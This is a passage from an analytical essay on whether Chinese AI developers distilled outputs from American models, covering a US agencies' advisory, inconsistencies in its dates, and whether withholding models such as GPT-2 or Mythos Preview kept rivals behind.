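Distillation could still have been important even if it supplied only billions of tokens, which is a small amount compared with a main training run. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, so 10 billion would be less than 0.1% of that. But developers can use distilled answers in post-training, where a much smaller set of good examples can change how a model reasons or writes code.

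The dates in the advisory can't all be right. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 after their first release, but that doesn't explain how it could have distilled those two models by mid-2025.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, in talks with the US in July, had already defended distillation as a standard technique. The agencies accept that it is a legitimate research method but object to how these companies used it. Reuters also quoted an unnamed US official as saying Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

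The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) agreed with the agencies, finding that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities taken from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offered a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success, that the company is very good at its work and has been building this line of models since 2021. Both could be true, because a company needs considerable skill to turn another model's answers into a strong model of its own.

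If the agencies are even partly right, keeping a model's answers private helps keep rivals behind. The models they listed for DeepSeek and Moonshot were all available to outsiders. The agencies alleged that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, about seven weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. Fable 5 was shut down for 19 days of that period. If the allegation is true, the classifiers Fable 5 had for detecting distillation did not stop it.

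Withholding a model doesn't stop rivals from learning from similar models that other labs sell. Anthropic could keep Z.ai from training on Mythos Preview's answers, but OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability. The agencies alleged that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

### If the models had come out at once

No case shows what rivals would have done if the developer had released its model immediately. GPT-2 comes closest, because OpenAI eventually published its weights. By not publishing them in February 2019, OpenAI kept the public from having a full-size GPT-2 for about six months, until the Brown students published theirs. It is unclear what other developers would have built with the weights in that time.

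Withholding Mythos Preview probably made little difference to OpenAI. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone when it announced it on 7 April, OpenAI would have had 16 days to learn from it before releasing GPT-5.5, almost certainly too little time to change much. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months after the announcement. If it had been able to train on Mythos Preview's answers, it might have finished sooner or built a stronger model, but nobody can say by how much.

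It is uncertain whether withholding Sora and o3 kept rivals further behind or helped them catch up. An earlier release would have given rivals something to copy, but it would also have given OpenAI customers, revenue and feedback, which it could have used to move further ahead. ChatGPT brought OpenAI all three while Google was holding back LaMDA.
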